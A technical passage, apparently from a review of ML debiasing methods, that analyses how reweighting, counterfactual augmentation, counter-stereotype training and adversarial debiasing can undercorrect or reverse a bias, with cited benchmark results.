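If merit is unrelated to the name, β equals ln(p/(1 − p)), as before. But if the A applicants in the data also had more experience, experience explains part of the agreement between names and decisions, and β is smaller, say 1. The right weight is then about 2.7. A developer who still uses 9, because the name agrees with the decision nine times as often as it disagrees, is left with a name effect of 1 − ln 9 = 1 − 2.20 = −1.20. For an applicant whose experience favours neither decision, the probability of a yes would be 23 per cent with an A name and 77 per cent with a B name.

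This happens because the weighted data show the same rate of yes decisions for both groups, even though the A group has more experience. A model can reproduce that only by marking an A applicant down relative to an equally experienced B applicant. In the extreme case, experience explains all of the agreement and β is zero, so any weight above 1 would create a name effect where there was none. If the B applicants have more experience instead, β is above 2.20, and a weight of 9 leaves some of the original dependency in place.

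So group counts alone don't give the right weight. A developer would have to test the model on counterfactual pairs at several weights and look for the one at which the signed effect reaches zero.

### How training methods set the weight

Group balancing divides the examples into groups by label and cue, and weights each example by the inverse of its group's size. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026), which searches for less biased subnetworks inside a trained network, gives the weights for a dataset with C classes and C cue values as 1/(Cp) for an agreeing example and (C − 1)/(C(1 − p)) for a disagreeing one. With two classes, the ratio of the disagreeing weight to the agreeing weight is p/(1 − p), the zero point of the first formula. With ten digits that each usually appear in their own colour, the ratio at p = 0.9 is 81, because the disagreeing tenth of the examples is spread over nine other colours.

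Some methods retrain only the network's last layer, which turns its internal representation into a prediction. Deep feature reweighting, described in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), does this on held-out data with equal numbers from each group. The cue then agrees with the label half the time, so L is zero without any extra weight. But the last layer can use only what the earlier layers provide. In *NeuronTune*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) analysed a two-layer linear model and found that retraining the last layer moved the weight on the legitimate features closer to its correct value but left the weight on the cue unchanged. In the earlier toy model, score = a × merit + b × cue, this would change a but not b. If a rises, a name swap will change fewer decisions, but it will still move the score by the same amount.

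Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, needs the group labels but no fixed weight. It minimises the loss of the group whose loss is currently highest. In the name-only example, lowering L reduces the loss on disagreeing examples and raises it on agreeing ones, and the two are equal at L = 0. Lowering L further would make the agreeing group's loss the highest, so training stops there. However, Group DRO balances the losses, not the effect of the name. If the disagreeing examples are harder for an unrelated reason, such as blurrier photographs, their loss is still higher at L = 0, and training can reduce it by pushing L below zero.

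In practice, Group DRO may not get that far. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that it failed on large networks. These networks fitted the training data perfectly, so they had almost no loss in any group, and their low accuracy on the worst group appeared only on new data. Adding a stronger penalty on large weights or stopping training early raised that accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks.

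Group labels are often unavailable, so other methods guess in which examples the cue points to the wrong label. *Just Train Twice* (2021), or JTT, first trains a model for a limited number of steps, since training for too long would leave no errors, and collects the training examples it gets wrong. Most of these should be examples where the cue is misleading. JTT then trains a second model on data that repeats each collected example, say, 20 times.

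The effective weight differs from the repetition factor because JTT misses some disagreeing examples and repeats some agreeing ones. Suppose p is 0.9, the factor is 20, and the first model misclassifies 80 per cent of the disagreeing examples.

| Agreeing examples that the first model also gets wrong | Effective w | L |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 8.3 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 13.6 | −0.41 |

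A more accurate guess about which examples disagree turns an undercorrection into a reversal if the factor stays the same. JTT guards against this by choosing the factor and the stopping time according to the error of the worst group in a validation set. The groups include the agreeing ones, so a large overshoot would show up as errors there. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) introduces AFR, which skips the separate list of errors and retrains the last layer with more weight on examples that the original model predicts poorly. AFR can also overshoot if it weights those examples too heavily.

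To build a bias-model ensemble, developers first train a *bias model* to predict the label from the cue. They freeze it, add its log-odds to those of a main model, and train the main model so that the sum fits the data, then discard the bias model. Since the name's total contribution has to be β, a bias model that contributes B leaves β − B for the main model. This is the reweighting formula with B in place of ln w, so a B of 3 has about the same effect as a weight of 20. An overconfident bias model, with B greater than β, reverses the main model's dependency on the name.

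Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, train two models in this way but use them to select data. They exaggerate the bias model's reliance on the cue by giving more weight to examples it already predicts well. Then they pick a tenth of the training data, starting with examples that are hard for the bias model, and train an ordinary model on that selection.

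Disagreeing examples can take up more than half of the selection in this procedure. If the bias model identified them perfectly, they would fill half of it when they made up 5 per cent of the data (L = 0), and four fifths when they made up 8 per cent (L = −1.39). This could not happen on cMNIST, a set of coloured digits where the cue agrees with the label in 99.5 per cent of examples, because the disagreeing examples could fill only a twentieth of the selection. Accuracy on the worst group there still rose from 56.6 to 83.4 per cent.

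Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, look for disagreeing examples in the representations of several networks, since a cue that is hard to separate in one may be clearer in another. They then retrain the last layer on batches that are half suspected disagreeing examples and half ordinary ones. If the ordinary examples all agree with the cue, mistakes in the suspected half leave L above zero. For example, if a fifth of the suspected examples actually agree with the cue, 60 per cent of the batch agrees with it, and L is 0.41. L can fall below zero only if some disagreeing examples remain in the ordinary half.

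### What worst-group accuracy says about direction

Papers on reweighting rarely report a signed effect. Fazla and Hashemi, Li and colleagues, and *Let Samples Speak* (2025) judge their methods by average and worst-group accuracy. The table gives both, in that order, for four standard benchmarks in *Let Samples Speak*. The cue is the background in Waterbirds, gender in CelebA (where the task is to recognise hair colour), negation words in MultiNLI, and mentions of identity groups in CivilComments.

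| Benchmark | Standard training | JTT | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 72.6 | 93.3 / 86.7 | 94.2 / 90.4 |
| CelebA | 95.6 / 47.2 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 91.3 / 82.0 |
| MultiNLI | 82.1 / 68.1 | 78.6 / 72.6 | 81.4 / 73.4 |
| CivilComments | 92.3 / 57.1 | 91.1 / 69.3 | 89.8 / 68.7 |

Both methods raised worst-group accuracy on every benchmark, by as much as 35 points, so they weakened the original dependencies. They also lowered average accuracy, which is expected because the cue helps on test data where it still agrees with the label.

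These figures don't show whether a dependency reversed. A model with 95 per cent accuracy on agreeing examples and 88 per cent on disagreeing ones has the same worst-group accuracy as a model with the two figures swapped. Average accuracy can help distinguish them. If 95 per cent of the test examples agree, the first model averages 94.7 per cent and the second 88.4. JTT's average on Waterbirds is 6.6 points above its worst-group accuracy, which makes a strong reversal unlikely, but a weak one is still possible because groups also differ in difficulty.

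Reporting accuracy separately for agreeing and disagreeing examples would be more informative. *BiasEdit* (2026), an image-editing method unrelated to the language-model editor of the same name, does this for training sets in which the cue always agrees with the label. Reweighting cannot help there because there are no disagreeing examples to upweight. Existing methods did very well on agreeing test images but often did worse than random guessing on disagreeing ones. *BiasEdit* creates the missing images by editing existing ones, and accuracy on disagreeing images improved significantly.

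### VQA-CP, a test that rewarded reversal

For several years, researchers measured progress on one kind of bias with a benchmark on which models that reversed the bias did better than models without it. In visual question answering, a model gets an image and a question about it. Models often guess from the question alone. For example, they can answer "tennis" to questions that start with "what sport" because most of those questions have that answer. The VQA-CP ("changing priors") benchmark rearranged an existing dataset so that the common answers to each type of question differed between training and test. A model that had only learned the common answers would fail the test.

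Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, pointed out that the training and test answers were close to inverses of each other. If "yes" was the usual answer to a type of question in training, "no" was usually right in the test. In the name example, this is like training with p = 0.9 and testing with p = 0.1. If the name were the only cue, a model with L = 0 would get half the test right, while a fully reversed one would get 90 per cent.

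They showed how much this helped by testing deliberately useless baselines. One used only the first few words of a question, counted how often each answer occurred with them in training, and picked an answer at random with those frequencies inverted. Another used an ordinary trained model but excluded its highest-scoring answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the test and on 8,000 examples held out from the training data.

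| Method | Yes/no, test | Yes/no, held out | Number, test | Number, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trained model | 43.0 | 79.5 | 12.2 | 49.6 |
| Same model, top answer ruled out | 82.4 | 44.1 | 27.6 | 25.0 |
| Random answers | 25.9 | 70.1 | 9.3 | 32.8 |
| Random answers, inverted | 83.3 | 55.4 | 49.3 | 11.1 |

The inverted baseline beat every published method on both yes/no and number questions without using any images. The best bias-model ensemble in the comparison, Learned-Mixin+H, scored 72.6 per cent on the yes/no questions and 31.1 per cent on the number questions.

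Two common practices had hidden the problem. VQA-CP had no validation set, so most researchers chose their settings by test score, which favoured the settings that reversed the answers most effectively. To check that a method still worked on ordinary data, they then retrained it on the original dataset, where answers were more balanced and there was much less to reverse. Teney and colleagues tested a penalty, similar to the published ones, that discouraged the model from answering correctly when it was shown a random image. At the penalty's strongest setting, yes/no accuracy on the held-out data fell from 79.5 to 64.2 per cent. When the model was retrained on the original dataset, the same penalty lowered accuracy only from 77.7 to 76.5 per cent.

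On questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor a number, inverting the frequencies scored almost nothing, because there were too many possible answers. A weaker version of the penalty raised test accuracy on these questions from 44.0 to 46.0 per cent, but held-out accuracy fell from 55.7 to 53.4. Teney and colleagues thought that a small gain with a small loss elsewhere might reflect a real improvement, and recommended judging methods on these questions alone.

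Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, built a replacement called VQA-VS. They left the training data in its natural proportions and made nine test sets, each from examples whose answers are rare given a particular cue, such as the question type, a keyword or an object in the image. Learned-Mixin+H improved on its underlying model in only a few of the nine. A model that avoids common answers could presumably still gain on these sets. But VQA-VS also includes a test set with the same proportions as the training data, and researchers run the same model on it, so they would see the model lose accuracy on common answers.

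### Adding counterfactual copies

Reweighting can use only existing examples, while counterfactual data augmentation makes new ones by copying each example, swapping the cue and keeping the label. If a résumé with an A name was labeled yes, the training data will also contain the same résumé with a B name, labeled yes.

Adding a name-swapped copy of every example avoids having to choose a weight. The name then agrees with the decision exactly half the time and is unrelated to experience and everything else in the résumé, so the best prediction from the augmented data ignores it. This holds even if A applicants really did have more experience, a case in which group balancing would have overshot. The copies don't affect other cues in the résumé, though, and correcting for one cue can make a model rely more on another. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra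 and colleagues, 2026) found this with images that contained two misleading cues.

The argument depends on swapping in both directions and on the swaps making sense. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, tested whether swaps in real text make sense. A person checked 100 decisions about whether and how to swap a sentence. When a program only exchanged words from a list, 40 per cent of the decisions were right for gender, 23 per cent for age and 6 per cent for religion. When a language model also checked the grammar and context, the figures rose to 77, 78 and 46 per cent. But the checks rejected so many swaps for age and religion that the balance between groups hardly changed. Gender is easier to swap because a sentence such as "The engineer said she would review the code" works equally well with "he", whereas writers seldom mention age or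 religion unless it matters to what they are saying.

Görge and colleagues also tested swaps in only one direction. Their text mentioned men about two and a half times as often as women, so they turned male sentences into female ones. They removed strongly stereotyped sentences too. They then trained three language models on the result and had each model complete sentences such as "The nurse is a", using ten jobs stereotyped as female and ten as male. Their score measures how far the female share of the completions is from one half. The table converts this score back into female shares.

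| Model and training text | Jobs stereotyped as female | Jobs stereotyped as male |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, original text | 85% | 29% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, corrected text | 95% | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, original text | 72% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, corrected text | 87% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original text | 60% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, corrected text | 74% | 53% |

For jobs stereotyped as male, the two Llama models ended up close to an even split, and Qwen went well past it. For jobs stereotyped as female, the share of female completions moved further from half in all three models. Görge and colleagues call this overcorrection, but these completions were mostly female to begin with, so the training increased an existing skew. Since the extra sentences were all female, the models used more female words for every job. The link between job and gender weakened, with the gap between the two kinds of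 job falling from 40 to 22 points in Llama-3.1-8B. The gap kept its original direction in all three models.

The comparison with the original text matters because some of the change comes from further training of any kind. On RedditBias, a benchmark where zero is ideal, Llama-3.1-8B scored −4.75 before extra training, −1.16 after training on the original text and −1.55 after training on the corrected text. The original text did slightly better, but a comparison with only the untouched model would make the correction look like a large success. Görge and colleagues also cite earlier work in which augmentation often hid a model's bias instead of resolving it.

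### Training on counter-stereotypes

Some developers train a model mostly or entirely on examples that contradict a stereotype. Removing the agreeing examples altogether is like making w infinite in the weight formula. L then has no lower limit, and its final value depends on when training stops.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, trained four models on the counter-stereotypical sentences from StereoSet, a benchmark that covers gender, profession, race and religion. Mistral-7B's stereotype score fell from 65.2 to 47.6, slightly past the ideal of 50. For Llama-3-8B, the direction of the remaining gender bias depended on the test. Its gender stereotype score fell from 75.3 to 69.1 on StereoSet, so most of the bias was still there. On CrowS-Pairs it fell from 60.3 to 40.1, a reversal about as large as the original bias.

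Training on equal numbers of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences gave the result the formula predicts. Liu and colleagues found that the overall score of Llama-3-8B rarely dropped below 50, however long they trained it. With direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make one text in a pair more probable than the other, the score kept falling as training continued, so the result depended on when they stopped.

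Liu and colleagues' own method, BiasUnlearn, trains a model to make stereotyped sentences less probable and counter-stereotyped ones more probable. Because both objectives shift the model in the same direction, they added two safeguards against overcorrecting. They mixed some counter-stereotyped sentences into the set to be unlearned, and whenever the score for a type of bias fell below 50 on a development set, they swapped the sets to be learned and unlearned, which reversed the direction of training. After 1,000 steps, GPT2-large scored 44.7 without the mixed-in sentences and 53.7 with them. The full method brought Mistral-7B to 49.9 and Llama-3-8B to 51.7.

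The second brake uses feedback to keep the model near a target, so a StereoSet score near 50 is not surprising. The CrowS-Pairs results are better evidence because training did not use that benchmark. Llama-3-8B scored 49.6 for gender, 50.3 for race and 52.4 for religion. These scores make a consistent preference in one direction unlikely, though opposite preferences on different examples could still cancel out.

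### Counter-stereotypical prompts

Developers can also put counter-stereotypes in the prompt, which requires no training. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave the model sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun refers to. On the sentences where the grammar allows only one answer, Llama-3-8B without a correction was right 98.4 per cent of the time when the answer fitted the stereotype for the pronoun's gender, and 91.5 per cent when it did not.

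They then began each prompt with a statement such as "All flutists are men, and all drummers are women", or the same statement with "most" instead of "all". In the table, *selection bias* is how much the pronoun's gender changes the rate at which the model picks an occupation, ignoring the direction of the change and averaging over 40 occupations. It also covers sentences where either answer is possible. The last column shows the correlation between each occupation's selection bias and the bias the model shows when it simply continues the text. A negative correlation means the two biases tend to have opposite directions.

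| Statement in the prompt | Accuracy, stereotyped | Accuracy, counter-stereotyped | Selection bias, points | Correlation with original biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 | 91.5 | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| "All" | 80.5 | 95.4 | 18.1 | −0.62 |
| "Most" | 95.4 | 96.6 | 9.3 | −0.47 |

With "all", the accuracy gap went from 6.9 points in favour of stereotyped sentences to 14.9 points against them. With the milder "most", the gap nearly closed, at 1.2 points against them, and accuracy was above 95 per cent for both kinds of sentence. A selection bias of 9.3 points remained despite the small accuracy gap, and the negative correlation shows that it tended to run against the original stereotypes, so "most" also reversed the bias, though by less than "all" did.

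Irrelevant statements such as "all people are alive" left the selection bias at about 29 points, so the prompt's content made the difference, not its length. With the "all" statement, the correlation also became negative for Llama-3-70B (−0.80) and Mistral-7B (−0.56), but for Falcon-40B it only fell from 0.97 to 0.87, so a prompt that reverses the bias in one model may barely affect it in another.

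Sivakumar and colleagues also gave Llama-3-8B 100 worked examples with counter-stereotypical answers, choosing more of them for the occupations with the strongest bias. Selection bias fell from 27.8 to 15.1 points. In sentences with only one possible answer, the bias often changed direction, even for strongly stereotyped jobs such as carpenter. In sentences where either answer was possible, the bias shrank but kept its direction.

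## Training against an adversary that tries to detect the cue

Adversarial debiasing changes the training objective, unlike reweighting and counterfactual copies, which change the training data. Developers train a second network, the *adversary*, to guess the cue from what the model computes, and they train the model to make those guesses fail. If no possible adversary could tell A applicants from B applicants, the model would have to give both groups the same range of scores. In practice, developers test only particular adversaries, which causes most of the method's problems.

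### The training objective

The usual design has three parts. An *encoder* turns the input into an internal representation, a *task head* uses the representation to predict the label, such as whether to interview an applicant, and the adversary uses the same representation to predict the cue. Each prediction has its own loss L, the same negative-log loss as in reweighting. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, write the two goals of training in essentially this form:

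adversary: minimise L(cue)

encoder and task head: minimise L(task) − λ L(cue)

The minus sign rewards the encoder when the adversary's loss rises, and λ sets how much that reward counts against accuracy on the task.

Developers usually train the encoder and the adversary together in one pass, using *gradient reversal*. Training passes a signal backwards from the losses to the input to determine how to adjust each weight. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the returning signal by −λ. The adversary's weights therefore move towards detecting the cue, while the encoder's weights move towards making it harder to detect. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) applies this design to hiring, with one head for the applicant's score and another for gender.

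### What the adversary reads

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, gave the adversary only the model's prediction. They proved that if the best possible adversary does no better than someone who knows only how common each group is, the predictions are statistically independent of the group. Any remaining link would let that adversary lower its loss. This independence, called *demographic parity*, means that both groups get a yes equally often. The guarantee covers only the prediction, so the representation behind it may still contain the cue, and a new task head could start using it.

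Training against an adversary that reads the representation can give a stronger guarantee. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) show in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that if the representation has the same distribution in every group, so does any score computed from it. But matching the distributions is harder, because the cue can be encoded anywhere in a list of several hundred numbers.

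The adversary's training data also affect which kind of fairness the model is pushed towards. In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. An adversary trained on everyone pushes the model towards demographic parity, while one trained only on high earners pushes it towards *equal opportunity*, where high earners in both groups are equally likely to be predicted to earn more than $50,000. Zhang and colleagues could also give the adversary the true label, which pushes the model towards *equalised odds*, where low earners in both groups must also have equal chances of that prediction.

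Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, gave an adversary the true label as well as the representation. They compared the fairest models that lost at most 5 per cent of accuracy. On tweets, a combined measure of the gaps between groups was 38.8 points without an adversary, 7.1 with a standard one and 4.8 with the label added. On biographies, the figures were 44.5, 38.0 and 36.3, so most of the gap remained with either adversary.

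All these guarantees concern group averages, and a model can satisfy them while responding strongly to the cue. In a toy example by Zhang and colleagues, a person's group r is 0 or 1, and a measurement u is on average one point higher in group 1. An ordinary model learned log-odds of about 0.7u + 0.7r. After adversarial training for demographic parity, it learned about 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. These predictions depend only on u − r, which has the same distribution in both groups, so the predictions also have the same distribution in both.

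For two people who both have a u of 0.5, the ordinary model gives the one in group 0 a 59 per cent chance of a yes and the one in group 1 a 74 per cent chance. The corrected model gives them 71 and 57 per cent. Changing only the group from 0 to 1 raises the log-odds by 0.7 in the ordinary model and lowers them by 0.6 in the corrected one, so the dependency has reversed at nearly full strength. Zhang and colleagues count this as a success, which it is if the aim is parity. The model has to lower group 1's scores to cancel that group's higher measurements, just as group balancing lowers A applicants' scores when they have more experience. Training worked as intended here, and a better adversary would not have prevented the reversal.

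### An adversary that is certain and wrong

A different kind of inversion can occur when training goes wrong. The encoder's reward grows without limit as the probability the adversary gives to the true group falls toward zero. Suppose the two groups are equally common, and the adversary gives the true group the same probability for every applicant.

| Probability given to the true group | Accuracy | Accuracy with answers swapped | Loss | Entropy |
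|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100% | 0% | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 4.61 | 0.06 |

The encoder gains most in the last row, where the adversary is confidently wrong. But anyone who swaps that adversary's answers can identify every applicant's group, so an accuracy of 0 per cent means that the representation contains full information about the cue. At 50 per cent, the adversary's answers contain none. An accuracy well below 50 per cent is therefore a bad sign. Elazar and Goldberg counted scores of 42.8 and 43.7 per cent from two of their classifiers as leaks of 7.2 and 6.3 points.

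With more than two groups, the adversary can learn something even if the probability it assigns to the true group doesn't change. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) compares two predictions for a person in the first of three groups. One gives the groups probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5, and the other gives each group 0.33. The standard objective treats the two as equally good because the true group gets 0.33 in both, even though the first prediction makes the third group about three times as likely as the second.

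Their remedy is to train the encoder to maximise the *entropy* of the adversary's prediction, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all groups get the same probability. In the table, entropy peaks at 0.50 and is equally low at 0.99 and 0.01, so the encoder is not rewarded for making the adversary confidently wrong. The encoder's objective also no longer depends on the true group, which helps when only some examples have group labels.

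A simplified calculation shows how the standard objective can lead to an inversion. Let e be how strongly the representation encodes the group and d be how strongly the adversary reads it, each with a sign for direction. When both are small, the adversary's advantage over chance is roughly e × d. If e is positive, training raises d, and a positive d then pushes e down through zero and into negative values. The adversary now does worse than chance until d turns negative too, and the cycle repeats in the other direction. The adversary's accuracy averages out to about chance over a full cycle, but the representation is free of the cue only when e passes through zero.

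With the entropy objective, the encoder instead reduces roughly the square of e × d, which pushes e towards zero whether e is positive or negative. Roy and Boddeti found the same contrast in a small game between linear models. With the task predictor's weight held at zero, training with the standard objective circled the solution, while training with the entropy objective converged on it.

They also tested complete networks by freezing the encoder and training a new adversary on its output. On photographs of faces, where the cue was the direction of the light, the new adversary was right 57 per cent of the time after standard adversarial training and 40 per cent after entropy training. On German credit data, where the cue was gender, the figures were 80.2 and 72.7 per cent. The figure for the original data was 80 per cent, so the standard objective had removed nothing measurable. The difference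 on American income data, 67.7 against 65.5 per cent, is weak evidence because about 67 per cent of the people in Beutel and colleagues' version of that dataset are men, so always guessing "man" would do about as well.

An inverted encoding can last only if the adversary is not fully trained. Roy and Boddeti prove that, for a fixed encoder, the best adversary assigns each group its true probability given the representation. If the encoder has swapped the codes for A and B, this adversary learns the swap and gets every answer right. The encoder can then raise the adversary's loss only by removing information, so the standard objective would also push the adversary's accuracy towards 50 per cent.

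An inverted encoding also does not reverse decisions by itself. If the encoder changes the code for an A name from +1 to −1, the task head can change the sign of its own weight, and the name affects the score as before. When the adversary reads only the prediction, no later layer can undo an inversion. If that adversary has learned that high scores indicate group A, the model can make it wrong by giving the high scores to group B. Stopping the training at that point would leave a reversed gap in outcomes.

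### Testing with a newly trained attacker

The training adversary may lag behind the encoder, so its accuracy is a poor measure of what the representation contains. Elazar and Goldberg tested this on tweets. Their networks predicted either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to detect the author's race (inferred from dialect and location), gender or age. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the *attacker*, on its representations. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and used the same data.

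During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50 per cent and stayed there. In the sentiment network, it was 49.0 per cent after 50 passes through the data, but the new attacker identified race 56.0 per cent of the time. The table gives the attacker's accuracy for all four combinations, with and without adversarial training.

| Task and protected attribute | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
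|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the detectable information about race in the sentiment network, but little of the information about gender. On 166,000 new tweets, the attacker trying to detect race in the sentiment network did even better, at 59.7 per cent. Attackers could also recover the attributes from the data used for adversarial training, so overfitting does not explain the leak. Rare words may be part of the reason, since the tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly across repeated attempts contained rarer words, which the encoder had had few chances to adjust.

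Strengthening the adversary reduced the leak only in some cases, and no setting removed it completely. With five adversaries at once, the attacker's accuracy in predicting race from the sentiment network fell to 54.8 per cent, but with two it rose to 57.4 per cent, and with ten the network could not learn the task. Larger adversaries and higher values of λ also helped for only some attributes.

Later work found the same problem. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary became less accurate during training, but a separate logistic regression still recovered much of the information afterwards. *PASS* (2025), on hiding private attributes in data, also compares the training adversary with a newly trained one and describes a critical weakness shared by methods of this type. Parikh and colleagues found that most well-known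 methods for removing demographic information, including adversarial ones, fail to remove it.

If the cue can still be recovered from the representation, a new task head or further training could use it, though this doesn't prove that the model already does.

### Leakage from the model's outputs

An attacker that reads the model's outputs comes closer to measuring how much the model uses the cue. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, trained attackers to guess the gender of people in photographs from a network's output scores for objects (in the COCO dataset) or actions (in imSitu). Some leakage of gender is unavoidable because men and women appear with different objects. The researchers therefore calculated how much the correct labels would leak after adding enough random errors to match the network's accuracy. The table compares this expected leakage with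 the network's actual leakage, in per cent.

| Training | COCO, actual | COCO, expected | imSitu, actual | imSitu, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.5 | 60.5 | 76.9 | 56.5 |
| Balanced data | 63.2 | 52.9 | 74.8 | 53.2 |
| Adversary | 64.9 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 56.0 |
| Balanced data and adversary | 54.9 | 52.4 | 57.5 | 52.9 |

Balancing the data so that each object or action appeared about equally often with men and women left the excess leakage almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled features are responsible. If children often appear in cooking scenes and more often with women, a network can associate children with cooking and then predict cooking too often for women. Training against the adversary cut the excess from 9.9 to 4.6 points on COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu, and lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by only 1 to 2 points. Blacking out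 the people in the COCO images reduced leakage about as much but lowered the F1 score by 12 points.

The same correction can look very different depending on whether we examine a model's representations or its outputs. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) responded to Elazar and Goldberg's results by training several adversaries with a penalty that stopped them from all learning to detect race in the same way. In the training data, 80 per cent of the tweets in African American English were happy and 80 per cent of those in Standard American English were sad, but the test data were balanced. The true-positive gap below is the difference between the two groups in how often the model recognises a happy tweet.

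| Training | Task accuracy | True-positive gap, points | Race recovered from last hidden layer | Race recovered from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 31.8 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Several adversaries, kept different | 74.5% | 8.4 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

The gap fell by almost three quarters, but race could still be recovered from the hidden layer nearly as often as before. The correction would look like a failure to someone who checked only the representation, even though the model's decisions had become much more equal and more accurate. By contrast, linear erasure, which removes directions from the representation, cut recovery from the hidden layer to 66.6 per cent but left a gap of 25.1 points. Race remained recoverable after adversarial training partly because most of the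 network was frozen, so training could not remove what those layers had already encoded.

The gaps grew again when the trade-off weight reached about 16; the chosen weight was 0.8. The gaps are absolute values, so it is unclear whether the original bias was returning or a reversed one was growing.

### The direction of the remaining gap

Most of the evidence on adversarial training points to hidden dependencies, and much less points to reversal. That may partly be because few studies could have detected a reversal. Studies usually report absolute gaps, and they compare groups of real people instead of changing the cue within a pair.

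Zhang and colleagues published enough detail to work out which sex the model favoured in one experiment, which aimed for equalised odds on the income data. Before the correction, the model predicted a high income for low-earning men 6.7 percentage points more often than for low-earning women, and for high-earning men 8.2 points more often than for high-earning women. Afterwards, the gaps were 0.5 and 1.1 points, still favouring men, and accuracy had fallen only from 86.0 to 84.5 per cent. The correction removed most of both gaps without reversing either. Neither remaining gap is statistically significant, but the test data contained only 590 high-earning women. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the second gap runs from about −3 to +5 points, so a small reversal is possible.

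The same paper attributes figures to Beutel and colleagues that may show a reversal. Without an adversary, the false-positive rate was 18.8 per cent for women and 12.0 per cent for men. With one, it was 3.1 per cent for women and 17.8 per cent for men, so the gap changed direction and more than doubled. However, Beutel and colleagues' paper gives only absolute gaps, and its baseline gaps don't match these figures.

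A related method produced a clearer reversal. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, predicted income while penalising any difference between men's and women's average scores above a set budget. Their training is "adversarial" in that it perturbs the inputs, but no network tries to guess the cue. The table gives the rate for men minus the rate for women, in points, on unperturbed data.

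| Model | Yes rate, ordinary training | Yes rate, with budget | Yes rate among high earners, ordinary training | Yes rate among high earners, with budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +19.0 | +9.1 | +12.2 | −3.0 |
| Small neural network | +18.6 | +10.0 | +8.0 | −8.7 |

Men still got a yes more often overall, but high-earning women now got one more often than high-earning men. Each figure is an average of only three runs. The last column varied by 4 to 5 points between runs, so the reversal is convincing for the neural network but doubtful for logistic regression.

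Differences in how common high earners are can produce this result without any flaw in training. Suppose 30 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women are high earners, and a model that ranks everyone perfectly must accept 20 per cent of each group. It accepts two thirds of the high-earning men, all of the high-earning women and a few women who earn less. An adversary that enforces demographic parity also requires equal acceptance rates. Parikh and colleagues confirmed that parity can conflict with equalised odds, using a method that did remove most of the demographic information. On a Dutch dataset, the parity gap fell from 0.30 to 0.01 while the equalised-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31. When they instead made the representation independent of the group among people with the same label, the equalised-odds gap fell to 0.03. These gaps are also absolute values, so they don't show whether the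 difference between the groups reversed.

The known reversals therefore come mainly from choosing parity as the target. None of these experiments shows that an adversary's confident but wrong prediction caused a reversed decision.

An adversary can also bring the estimate of a signed effect back to its correct value. Sanford, Ayers and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery*, used satellite images to predict forest cover and estimate how roads affect forests. In a simulation where roads had no effect, they made the images greener in places that were less likely to have a road. With an ordinary model, the estimated effect of roads was negative. When they added an adversary to detect any link between roads and the model's prediction errors, the estimates from 100 runs centred on zero. On real data from West Africa, the ordinary model overstated the link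 between roads and forest loss, and adding the adversary brought the estimate back to the one from hand-labelled images.

The adversary was a linear regression, which detects a negative link to the cue as easily as a positive one. Once it is fully fitted, its loss is highest when the link is zero, so the model gains nothing by pushing the link past zero. Even so, a single run did not always give a good result, and the ordinary model was sometimes closer to the truth.

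## Removing a cue from the model's internal representation

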